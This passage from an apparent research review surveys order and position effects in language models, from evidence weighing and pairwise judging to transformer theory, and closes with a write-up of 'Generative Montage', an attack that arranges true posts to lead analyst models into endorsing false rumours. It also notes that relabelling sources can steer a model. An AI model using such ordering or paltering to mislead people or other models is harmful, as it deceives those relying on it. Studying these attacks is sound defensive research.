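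This was a weak test of careful reasoning because the model had to reply with only a number. The researchers didn't ask it to reason in writing because that would have added intermediate steps, which the experiment was already varying. *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models* also reports that changes to the prompt varied in how well they worked.

### When the model has to commit itself

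In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths studied whether it matters if a model has to judge evidence as it arrives or only at the end. They found that many models responded to this timing differently from people, and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors.

The second finding seems to conflict with the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 in the guilt study, but that study compared only two models from one company on six cases, so the fall could easily be an exception to a trend across many models. The first finding is harder to reconcile with the guilt ratings, where an early question strengthened the recency effect in people and in both models. The design may partly explain this, since the guilt study used only two blocks of evidence, which pointed in opposite directions. With many small items, a model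 that answers as it goes has to revise its judgement much more often. Running both procedures on the same models and cases would show whether the disagreement is real.

Models can also fail to revise their first answer. *DERELAB (2026)* tested whether models drop a conclusion when later information undermines it, such as an exception to a rule that normally holds. GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" in only 3.5% of such cases. Gemma-4-12B, a much smaller model, showed only a slight bias towards its first answer, and Qwen3-32B showed almost none on the same kind of problem when it reasoned at length first. This test doesn't measure an order effect, because the later information should override the earlier. But if a model rarely changes its first answer, whoever supplies the first evidence has an advantage.

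In the guilt study, the last block of evidence was also the one that contradicted what came before, so either property could explain its extra influence. Bessis and colleagues suggest using filler text to separate the two effects. In a test of this kind, Igoe and colleagues put one piece of evidence at four positions in a list of ten and filled the other nine places with neutral text. In four of the model versions they tested, the evidence moved the stated probability further when it came first, so a primacy effect can occur even without opposing evidence.

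Reasoning before answering reduced this advantage. In Qwen3 it fell by 0.49 decibans (one deciban is 0.23 nats of log-odds), a small change that would move a probability from 50% to about 53%.

### Reordered findings in medical diagnosis

The model gave its guilt ratings after reading the whole case. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead let nine models decide when to stop reading. They used 1,050 cases from medical case reports and presented the findings one at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, the model could wait for another or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses.

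The researchers used three other models to identify the decisive finding, the point at which the evidence first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. They kept only the cases where all three agreed. They then rearranged the findings before the decisive one and left everything else in place.

Reordering changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model chose a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders.

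Models often answered too soon, which partly explains the order effect. Qwen3-8B chose a diagnosis before receiving the decisive finding in 99% of cases. A model that stops early has received different evidence in the two orders, so its mistake may come from stopping too soon rather than from how it weighed the findings.

Reasoning at length made this worse, raising the share of early answers to between 94% and 99.7% in the seven models the researchers tested with it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 25% to 97%, and the model's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

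Stopping early does not fully explain the effect of order. In some cases the model waited for the decisive finding in both orders, so it had the same information. Its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were similar, but the outcomes still often differed. This can happen if a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, because a small difference in confidence can determine whether it answers or waits.

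The beliefs sometimes differed more than "similar" suggests. Feng and colleagues compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence ranged from 0.009 to 0.044 across models. For comparison, if a model splits its belief 80–20 between two diagnoses in one order and 60–40 in the other, the divergence is 0.024 in nats or 0.035 in bits. The averages for the least stable models are therefore consistent with shifts of 20 percentage points or more, or with a few complete reversals among many cases that barely changed.

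Some of the changed outcomes may also reflect a more general instability in the model's responses. In a separate test, the researchers inserted either a repeated finding or irrelevant text into each case. Neither added diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. So order probably accounts for less than the full 29.0% to 52.9%.

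### Choosing between two candidates

When a model compares two candidates, swapping their order can change its choice. This matters less if the model considers them equally good, because it has to break the tie somehow. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) examined whether order only breaks ties or also overrides real preferences. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two résumés or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality levels and compared options within the same level.

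All three models favoured the first option when both options were very good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different quality levels. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first only at the highest level, while Llama 3 8B favoured it at the top two. Given three options, some models favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest quality level when its randomness setting was zero.

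When models chose between two colours without randomness, position decided at least 98% of choices, which could mean that the models had no preferences. To look for hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues increased the randomness and repeated the questions many times. In their example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. Without randomness, the model always chooses the first option. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, the model chooses B 87.5% of the time when B is first and 37.5% when it is second. The average is 62.5%, which reveals the preference for B.

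In eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour level, the models had a preference that position had overridden. The pattern was similar for résumés, and in one pair the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one candidate as the other. Order can therefore make a model pick the option it otherwise rates lower. The researchers had matched the options for quality, though, so the choices were close.

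A comparison with a known right answer better shows how much order effects hurt accuracy. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair described an experiment from a published paper. The other was a copy with a deliberate flaw, typically made by changing only 2% of the text. The model had to say which design was sounder, once with the proposals in each order. Checks by human experts suggest that about 86% of the pairs are valid.

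Claude Opus 4.6 was right in one order and wrong in the other for 871 pairs, or 47%. Random guessing would give 50%, but with the correct answers split evenly between the two orders. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first. In these cases they had picked the first design both times, which is a primacy effect.

Order affected how Opus 4.6 judged flaws it was able to find. When it was right in only one order, its reasoning for the correct answer identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed runs a warning sign in one order and a good solution in the other.

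Even when they were right in both orders, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the flawed design came first. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed one first may distort how a model judges the sound one, but say they have no clear explanation.

The 47% overstates how often Opus 4.6 would contradict itself in ordinary use. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models, and the figure includes random variation because they ran each order only once.

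### Answer options, documents and summaries

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to every multiple-choice question to position A, then to B, C and D, and compared models' accuracy at each position. When models answered English questions directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The gap did not shrink steadily with size, though. It was 7.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters.

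Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for most models. DeepSeek-V4's fell from 8.1 points to 1.5. But some models still had much larger gaps in other languages than in English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. A model that passes an order test in English may therefore fail it in another language.

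Li and colleagues also gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The gap between positions, averaged over four languages, was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.2 and 4.1 for the others. Most models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. The gaps can be much larger when the problem itself moves within a long prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs (2026)* reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by up to 94 points when the problem moved from the end to the middle, although some models were barely affected.

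In these tests, one position held something the model needed and the others held distractions. When all the documents matter, order can affect how much each one contributes. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral in each set. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders.

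The overviews were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, according to BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. The second and third positions did not differ reliably. Position had a modest effect, explaining about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones. Ma found no significant effect on measures of shared wording or of whether the articles supported the overview's statements. The first article may therefore have influenced the emphasis without making the overview less accurate, though these measures don't test whether readers would notice a slant.

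Documents can also contradict each other. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short documents that recommended different answers. In one pair, one document recommended Agile and the other Waterfall, two project management methods, and the model had to choose one of those two words.

Fitch tested each pair of words in four versions, changing which document came first and which word the newer document recommended. This separates the effect of position from a preference for a word or for the newer document. Suppose the model leans towards "Waterfall" by 0.5 nats whatever the documents say, towards the newer document by 1 nat and towards the first document by 0.4. The log-odds for "Waterfall" are then:

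| | Waterfall document first | Waterfall document second |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall document is newer | 0.5 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.1 |
| Waterfall document is older | 0.5 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.9 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Half the difference between the averages is 0.4, the effect of position. The other two preferences cancel out.

Across 13 word pairs, the first document had an advantage in all ten conditions of the experiment. The advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats, which would turn an even choice into a 54% to 71% chance of choosing the first document's answer. The two documents disagreed about the same thing in every condition, and only the headings and phrasing changed. The effect tended to be larger when the documents were identical apart from the answer. Testing a single template is therefore not enough to measure the size of a model's primacy effect.

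Wording also mattered more than position when the two competed. When the text presented one source as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, this framing had about four times the effect of order. Someone trying to steer this model would have more effect by relabelling a document than by moving it. The experiment tested only one small model on very short prompts, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

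In some tests, position makes little difference. *AMEL (2026)* placed five slanted turns in a 50-turn conversation and measured how much they biased later judgements of code. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B showed about the same bias whether the five turns came at the start, came at the end or were spread throughout. All five pushed in the same direction, so the test did not vary the order of opposing material.

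### Premises in an inconvenient order

The order of premises causes a different problem, because a reasoner has to combine them in a particular sequence. For example, the premises might be "Cara is taller than Dev. Ann is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cara." Anyone working out who is tallest will probably start with the second sentence, then use the third and the first. Researchers showed in 2024 that language models solved such problems less often when the premises were out of sequence.

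Newer models still do better when a problem gives facts in the order the solution uses them. *The Curse of Verbalization (2026)* found that rewriting mathematics problems this way consistently improved the results of leading models. The paper suggests that models learn from human writing to restate information in the order they received it, even when the solution needs another order.

To test this without relying on mathematical knowledge, the researchers made up problems with nonsense terms and measured how flexibly twelve models could depart from the given order. This flexibility correlated at 0.87 with the models' reasoning rankings on LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers. Stronger models seem less tied to the order of presentation, but a correlation across twelve models can't establish whether flexibility makes them stronger.

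Someone could use scrambled premises to make a model fail, but they would be less useful for leading it to a chosen conclusion because they do not favour any particular answer.

### Which effect to expect, and whether stronger models are steadier

Models are more likely to show a primacy effect when choosing between competing texts, as with the experiment proposals and the conflicting documents, and a recency effect when weighing opposing evidence about one person or claim, as in the guilt study. The form of the question may matter as much as the material, as it did in Hämäläinen's study, where GPT-4o either compared candidates side by side or scored them separately.

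This is only a rough guide. The models Yin and colleagues tested favoured the second of two weak résumés, and Zarei and colleagues turned a judge's primacy effect into a recency effect by moving the source article to the end of the prompt. Anyone who needs to know the direction of the effect has to test the model with the prompt they intend to use.

Newer models are not always steadier, even within one family. The table shows how often models in the *Tampered ML* test were right in only one order:

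| Family | Older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5.2: 21%; 5.4: 16%; 5.5: 14% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 33%; 4.6: 47%; 4.7: 23% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5: 24%; 4.6: 30% |

The GPT models improved with each version, while Claude Opus became much less consistent before it improved. The strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, picked the sound design in 86% to 88% of individual comparisons, but did so in both orders for only 78% to 79% of pairs. They were therefore right in only one order for roughly 14% to 20% of pairs, about the same share as for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

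Which models are most sensitive to order can also depend on the task. GPT-5.4 was one of the steadier models at finding flawed experiments, but it was the most sensitive to position when Lech Mazur (2026) had models compare stories. On average, the models in that comparison chose the first story 63% of the time. If each pair appeared in both orders, the order must have changed their choice for at least 26% of pairs. GPT-5.4 may have done so differently on the two tasks because a flawed experiment gives the model something definite to find, whereas which story is better is largely a matter of taste.

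More reasoning usually reduces the effect of order but doesn't reliably remove it. Models that spent more effort on the experiment proposals were more often right in both orders. With extended reasoning, the DeepSeek models that Li and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. But NeuronFeed describes a study of multiple-choice questions in which position bias grew with the length of the reasoning in 12 of 13 set-ups, even after allowing for accuracy. These results are compatible because reasoning can reduce a model's average bias while the bias remains greatest on the questions it reasons about longest.

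## Why does position matter inside a language model?

Order effects appear in many model families, which suggests a common cause in how the models work or how developers train them. Most research on that cause concerns a related problem called "lost in the middle", in which a model uses information near the beginning or end of a long text better than information in between. Accuracy plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve. Explanations of this curve show why a transformer is sensitive to order at all, but they are much less useful for predicting which side of an argument a model will favor.

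### How information reaches the last position

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It predicts the next token from the list at the last position, so earlier text can affect the reply only if information from it reaches that position.

In each layer, attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of information from other positions and itself, with weights that depend on the content. The causal mask restricts this average to the position itself and earlier ones, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not have access to it in advance. A residual connection adds the result to what the position already held. Positional encodings supply information about each token's position. ALiBi reduces attention to more distant tokens. RoPE rotates the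 vectors used to compute the attention weights by an angle that depends on position, which tends to have a similar but weaker effect.

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last one. This advantage grows from layer to layer. From the second layer on, a position that attends to other positions also receives the information they have already gathered from earlier tokens.

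Residual connections favour late tokens because they preserve what each position already holds, and the last position starts with the most recent token. Position encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens also favour late tokens.

### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and every position gives equal weight to itself and each earlier position. After the first layer, position 1 holds only token 1, position 2 holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, and position 3 holds a third of each token. In the second layer, position 3 averages these three mixtures. Its share of token 1 is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61, its share of token 2 is (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.28, and its share of token 3 is (1/3) / 3 = 0.11.

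Adding residual connections changes the example so that each position keeps half of what it had and takes the other half from attention. After one layer, position 2 holds 1/4 of token 1 and 3/4 of token 2, and position 3 holds 1/6 of token 1, 1/6 of token 2 and 2/3 of token 3. After two layers, position 3 holds 0.32 of token 1, 0.24 of token 2 and 0.44 of token 3. The middle token has the smallest share, so the profile is already U-shaped.

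The same calculation for ten layers gives a different picture:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 layers, half residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 layers, attention only | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 10 layers, half residual | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The first token ends up dominating in both cases. Residual connections of this strength slow the drift towards it but don't stop it.

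### Why don't real models use only the first token?

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the drift is general in models with attention and a causal mask but no residual connections. As layers are added, the first token's share of every position approaches 100%. The proof assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, so every visible token always gets at least a little attention.

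This account is incomplete, because real models have dozens of layers and still make use of later text. Positional encodings explain only part of the discrepancy. With an ALiBi-style penalty, the attention to a token falls exponentially with its distance, but the number of routes through the layers from that token to the last position rises with distance. Wu and colleagues found that the two effects balance at roughly *t* / (e^*m* − 1) tokens before the end, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the strength of the penalty. With ten layers, influence peaks about 8 tokens back if *m* is 0.8, and about 95 tokens back if it is 0.1. A stronger penalty therefore shifts influence toward recent text, and more layers shift it toward early text. But the resulting profile has a single peak, so it does not explain the U shape.

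Two theories published in 2026 fill the gap by putting the residual connections back.

### A formula for untrained models

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the profile of a model before any training. The weights are then random numbers and attention is close to uniform, as in the three-token example, so the same calculation can be extended to a long prompt and any number of layers. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, and let *H* be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the density of influence is

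(ln(1/*x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

The area under this curve over any stretch of the prompt is that stretch's share of the total influence. With one layer the curve is flat, and the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the influence. With two layers it has 33%, and with four layers 80%.

To add residual connections, imagine tracing information back from the last position through the layers. In each layer, the information came through attention with probability α and through the residual connection with probability 1 − α. If it came through attention *r* times, its origin follows the formula above for *r* layers. If it never came through attention, it was at the last position all along. The full profile is therefore a spike of (1 − α)^*H* at the last token, plus the sum, for *r* from 1 to *H*, of

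(probability of *r* attention steps in *H* layers) × (ln(1/*x*))^(*r* − 1) / (*r* − 1)!

where the probability is the one for getting *r* heads in *H* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

The height of the spike depends heavily on α. In a 24-layer model, the last token keeps 29% of the influence through this route if α is 0.05, but only 0.000006% if α is 0.5. A pronounced U-shape therefore requires each layer to change its input only slightly.

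Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and a context of 2,048 tokens. He measured how much a small change to each input token changed the result at the last position. The measured ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking the theory predicted. Removing RoPE, which encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, made almost no difference. When the weights are random, those vectors point in random directions, and rotating a random direction gives another random direction. So the U-shape in this untrained model can't come from its positional encoding or from anything in human language.

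The U-shape persisted after training. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times after it. Training also added features that the formula lacks. The trained model had sharp peaks of influence where one document ended and another began, even without a marker between them, and the spike at the last token had spread over the final 10–15% of the prompt.

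In the untrained profile, influence falls steadily from the beginning of the prompt to the end, except for a spike at the last token. That token is usually part of the question or the instructions, not of the last piece of evidence, so the formula by itself would favour whichever evidence came first. If late evidence gets an advantage, it must come from something else, such as the positional encoding or training.

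### Three forces in trained models

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer in trained models relies on attention and how much on its residual connection. They used these measurements to predict the influence of every position.

In their theory, three forces affect how much influence each token has. Under the causal mask, each additional layer shifts influence towards earlier tokens. Stronger residual connections shift it towards later tokens, as do positional encodings that favour nearby text. These results hold if later tokens attend, on average, to later positions than earlier tokens do. The researchers checked this assumption in their models and found only rare, tiny violations.

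The theory also gives an exact condition for collapse onto the first token. It depends on each layer's attention share, meaning the weight on attention in that layer. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum of these shares stays bounded as layers are added, and otherwise their influence shrinks to zero.

In the three-token example, if every layer has an attention share of 1/2, the total of the shares grows without limit as layers are added, which is why the first token had 90% after ten layers. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total never exceeds 1, and the last token keeps about 47% of its own position however many layers follow. But if the shares shrink more slowly, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total still grows without limit, and the first token slowly comes to dominate.

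Residual connections alone therefore don't prevent the collapse that Wu and colleagues predicted. A real model has a finite number of layers, and it can keep a U-shaped profile because those layers mix too little information for the collapse to get far. Chowdhury's theory avoids collapse for the same reason. It gives every layer the same attention share, so the profile would also collapse with infinitely many layers.

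Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with measured influence in ten models, including BLOOM with 176 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Each model read three kinds of text, for a total of 30 settings. They scored each prediction by the average distance, as a fraction of the prompt's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The average discrepancy was 0.62 for a theory with attention only and 0.60 for one that gave attention a fixed share of one half. It fell to 0.09 when the theory used the measured shares.

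A discrepancy of 0.62 means that the theory misplaces the influence by well over half the prompt's length. It puts all the influence on the first token, when most of it is in the later part of the prompt. The new theory did better in all 30 settings, although its accuracy varied. On one type of text, its discrepancy was 0.02 for MPT-30B and 0.15 for the smaller MPT-7B.

The researchers also strengthened or weakened the attention part of the layers in six models and used the theory to predict whether influence at the beginning and end of the prompt would rise or fall. All 24 predictions had the right direction. Correctly predicting the effect of a change is stronger evidence for the theory than a good fit.

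Chowdhury objects that this theory is partly circular as an account of architecture, because the attention shares come from trained models and may reflect what those models learned. The objection has some force, since for the models with RoPE, Herasimchyk and colleagues also had to use attention patterns averaged over real text, which brought in some learned content. However, they never used the measured influence profiles to set the attention shares, so the theory's close match to those profiles is a real success. Chowdhury explains where the bias starts, while Herasimchyk and colleagues describe what it looks like after training.

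Neither theory shows that every transformer must have a U-shaped profile, although Chowdhury calls the lost-in-the-middle problem a "structural inevitability". *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) analyses how sensitivity to each position changes during training. Huan and Yuan found that the mask can amplify the influence of early positions and that residual connections can preserve an existing preference for late ones, but that neither forces a U-shape on its own. The profile also depends on the model's weights, the task and the data. Herasimchyk and colleagues likewise say that some combinations of attention patterns and attention shares would not produce a U.

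### What training contributes

A rival account explains the U-shape as an adaptation to a mixture of two demands in training. In ordinary text, the next word often depends on the last few sentences, so a model that favours recent material will usually predict better. But some tasks, such as summarising, require the whole text.

*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. The models saw lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, they had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running span task, they had to repeat only the last few nouns, between one and seven. Because the lists were random, no position was more meaningful than another, so the models could not pick up a bias from the way people write.

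The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Models trained on free recall remembered nearly everything and tended to start with the first nouns on the list. Those trained on running span favoured the last ones. Training the GPT-2 models on both tasks together made their accuracy U-shaped. With the same training, Llama still recalled almost the whole list but tended to start from either the beginning or the end.

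The recency effect is easy to explain, since the running span task asks for recent nouns more often. The primacy effect is more surprising because free recall rewards every position equally. To find out whether it came from reading in one direction, Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to two other designs:

| Design | How it takes in the list | Result on free recall |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformer (GPT-2, Llama) | Each position sees only earlier ones | Starts with the first nouns |
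| Recurrent network | Reads one item at a time and updates a memory | Strong primacy effect |
| Encoder-decoder transformer (T5) | Each position in the list sees all the others | No primacy effect |

The comparison suggests that primacy comes from processing the list in one direction, whether or not the model uses attention. It isn't conclusive, because T5 differs from the other designs in more ways than its attention mask.

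The study also examined attention sinks, which are early tokens, usually the first, that attract a very large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and reduced accuracy on free recall, especially for the first item. It made no significant difference on the running span task. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms in these models.

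Wu and colleagues found a similar role for training in small attention networks that had to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere during training, the networks favoured early positions, and networks with more layers did so more strongly. Accuracy became U-shaped only when the correct item was always first or last in training, and not when the training data favoured just the beginning, just the middle or just the end.

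This result can be consistent with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shape before training began, because he measured influence and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy. A model can be much less sensitive to tokens in the middle and still answer correctly, as long as enough of their information gets through. Llama's near-perfect recall in the memory experiment shows that accuracy can be almost flat across positions even with a causal mask. The architecture makes some positions easier to use than others, and training determines how much that matters for a given task.

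### Models without attention

If the causal mask were the only source of the U-shape, models without attention should not have one. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are a good test. Instead of attention, they use a fixed-size memory that they update as they read each token in turn.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested two Mamba models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on lists of invented facts such as "Mike likes Sara". The prompt ended with "Mike likes", and the model had to supply the name. Accuracy was highest for facts at the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle.

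Mamba has a recency effect because its memory of older tokens fades by some fraction at every step, so the latest tokens have faded least. Putting random tokens between the list of facts and the question lowered accuracy, most clearly for the last facts. The primacy effect came from a small number of memory channels that fade very slowly. Blocking these channels while the model read the first fact sharply reduced its recall of that fact, while blocking the same number of random channels had little effect.

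The content of the list mattered too. Accuracy in the middle fell further when every fact used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Position alone cannot explain this difference, because the facts were in the same places in both cases.

In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) found a different pattern in S4, an earlier state-space design. A one-layer network read up to 256 random numbers and then had to say whether other numbers had appeared in the list. It remembered the first numbers best and showed no recency effect, although the theory behind its design implies a memory that fades with time. An LSTM, a traditional recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network showed a strong primacy effect, but it had to repeat the whole list instead of answering yes or no. So even among models that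 read one token at a time, the effect of position depends on the design and the task. Morita could not compare these models with a transformer or Mamba because both got perfect scores.

### From influence to belief

All this explains why information reaches the answer better from some positions than from others. It is far from enough to explain why a model outputs a guilty verdict when the incriminating evidence comes last.

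The two 2026 theories concern influence, meaning how much the output would change if a token changed slightly. Influence measures the size of that change but not which conclusion it would favor. An alibi in an influential position could greatly lower the probability of guilt if it is convincing, or raise it if it looks like a lie. The model could also take full account of a passage and reject it. Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues both acknowledge that their theories do not directly predict how accurately a model retrieves information. To form a belief, the model must also weigh what it retrieves.

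Suppose a model had a fixed preference for certain positions and always gave 60% of its weight to the first of two opposing arguments and 40% to the second. The first argument would then have the advantage whatever the topic and however the question was phrased. If the advantage moves to the second argument when only the question changes, the preference is not fixed.

The direction of position bias can change with the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini favoured the option listed first by up to 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer in an open format. It favoured the option listed last by up to 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions, and by up to 12.9 points when it had to choose between the options. Order had little effect on most of the other models in the study, which is a further problem for any theory that predicts the same bias in all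 of them.

The quality of the options can also reverse the direction of the order effect, as it did with Yin and colleagues' résumés. Cekinmez and colleagues found that the timing of the question matters too, but timing is a less clean test because a question asked partway through the evidence moves later items further along and adds the model's reply to the context.

Results are equally mixed when sources conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models did better with the correct evidence before or after evidence that contradicted it. The better order varied considerably with the model and the type of conflict. Some easily misled models, such as Qwen3-8B, did notably better when the correct evidence came first. Order generally affected reasoning models less, and it affected o3-mini the least.

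In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), models given an image or a recording and a text that contradicted it gave more weight to the image or recording when it came last. But when the researchers replaced the image with a second text and swapped the order of the two texts, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations of model and test, so its direction was inconsistent. Adding neutral tokens between the image and the text strengthened the original order effect in five combinations and weakened it in the sixth. If a steady decline in influence with distance were the whole explanation, the extra tokens should have had a more uniform effect.

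One result from the same experiments does suggest a cause that instructions can't easily override. When the models were told to believe the image if the two sources disagreed, the order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size. The models either couldn't apply the instruction consistently or applied it after position had already affected how they read the sources.

The most plausible account is that architecture and training together give a model a default sensitivity to position, which the content and the question then modify. Attention weights depend on content, so a trained model can focus on a relevant passage wherever it appears. Different questions can make different parts of the same evidence relevant, which changes which position has the advantage. This would explain why order effects are common but inconsistent in direction, and why a developer who wants a model that ignores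 order by design has to change the attention mask or the positional encodings.

Influence profiles alone cannot confirm this account. A better test would repeat Herasimchyk and colleagues' intervention on a model that is judging evidence. Researchers would strengthen or weaken the attention part of its layers, present the same case in both orders and see whether the verdicts shift as the theory predicts. If influence moved towards the end of the prompt but the order effect stayed the same, the cause would have to be how the model weighs evidence after finding it.

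## Can true statements alone lead a model to a false belief?

A tenant asks whether a flat has ever had damp, and the landlord replies, "We repainted every room in the spring." The reply is true, but he repainted to hide the stains. Psychologists call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements rather than lies. It also differs from keeping quiet, because the landlord offers a fact to create the wrong impression.

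A landlord can mislead a tenant by making a true statement about a flat without mentioning that it is damp. The tenant assumes that a landlord who knew about damp would mention it. Checking the landlord's statement won't reveal the omission, because the statement is true. If language models make the same kind of assumption about missing information, removing false statements from their input will not be enough to protect them.

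### An attack built from true posts

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues published a large test of paltering on language models. They call their attack Generative Montage, after the film technique of joining shots so that viewers see a connection between them. They took their material from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations in which journalists had labelled rumours as true, false or unverified. They used six events: the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Sydney café siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings plane crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view.

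The target claims were 1,090 rumours labelled false or unverified. The source material was 4,950 items labelled either true or not a rumour. For each target, GPT-4.1-mini drafted a narrative from the source items, turned the draft into an ordered series of short posts, and reviewed both for accuracy and persuasiveness. It could not present the target as an established fact, and the researchers withheld any source item that stated it. The posts then appeared in a simulated feed under different account names.

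Another model, the analyst, read the feed without knowing the target claim. It reported what it took to be the main claim, with its reasons and its confidence. The researchers then showed it the target and asked whether the feed supported it. They did this five times per target with each of 14 models. The acceptance rate is the share of runs in which the analyst endorsed the target. This rate counts only the second answer, so it doesn't show how often a model arrived at the target unprompted.

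Twelve of the 14 models had acceptance rates above 65%. The averages were 74.4% for commercial models and 70.3% for open-weight ones.

| Family | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 3: 91.5%; 3.5: 76.7%; 4.5: 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | mini: 83.1%; full: 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano: 85.5%; mini: 72.7%; full: 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 55.4%; 7B: 67.1%; 14B: 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 1.5B: 71.6%; 7B: 79.2%; 14B: 76.8% |

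In the commercial families, newer or larger models accepted fewer rumours, but in the Qwen family they accepted more. The distilled DeepSeek models, trained to reason at length, accepted more rumours than Qwen models of the same size. Asking Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B to reason step by step also raised their acceptance of rumours about the Charlie Hebdo event, by 3.1 and 6.8 points respectively.

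These rates appear to rest on far fewer than 1,090 distinct claims. PHEME labels whole conversations, and many conversations are about the same rumour. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) lists 126 rumour conversations for the Putin event but describes it as having a single rumour story at its core. Most of the acceptance rates for that event, such as 16.7%, 63.3% and 86.7%, are multiples of one-thirtieth, as they would be with six targets and five runs each. The same arithmetic across all six events gives about 158 targets, which is also the number of deduplicated rumours that Hu and colleagues used in a later experiment.

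A sample of 158 targets is large enough to show that acceptance was high. Even if the five runs on each target always agreed, the margin of error on a rate of 74% would be about 7 points. But small differences between models or prompting methods could easily be due to chance.

### Why a second opinion didn't help

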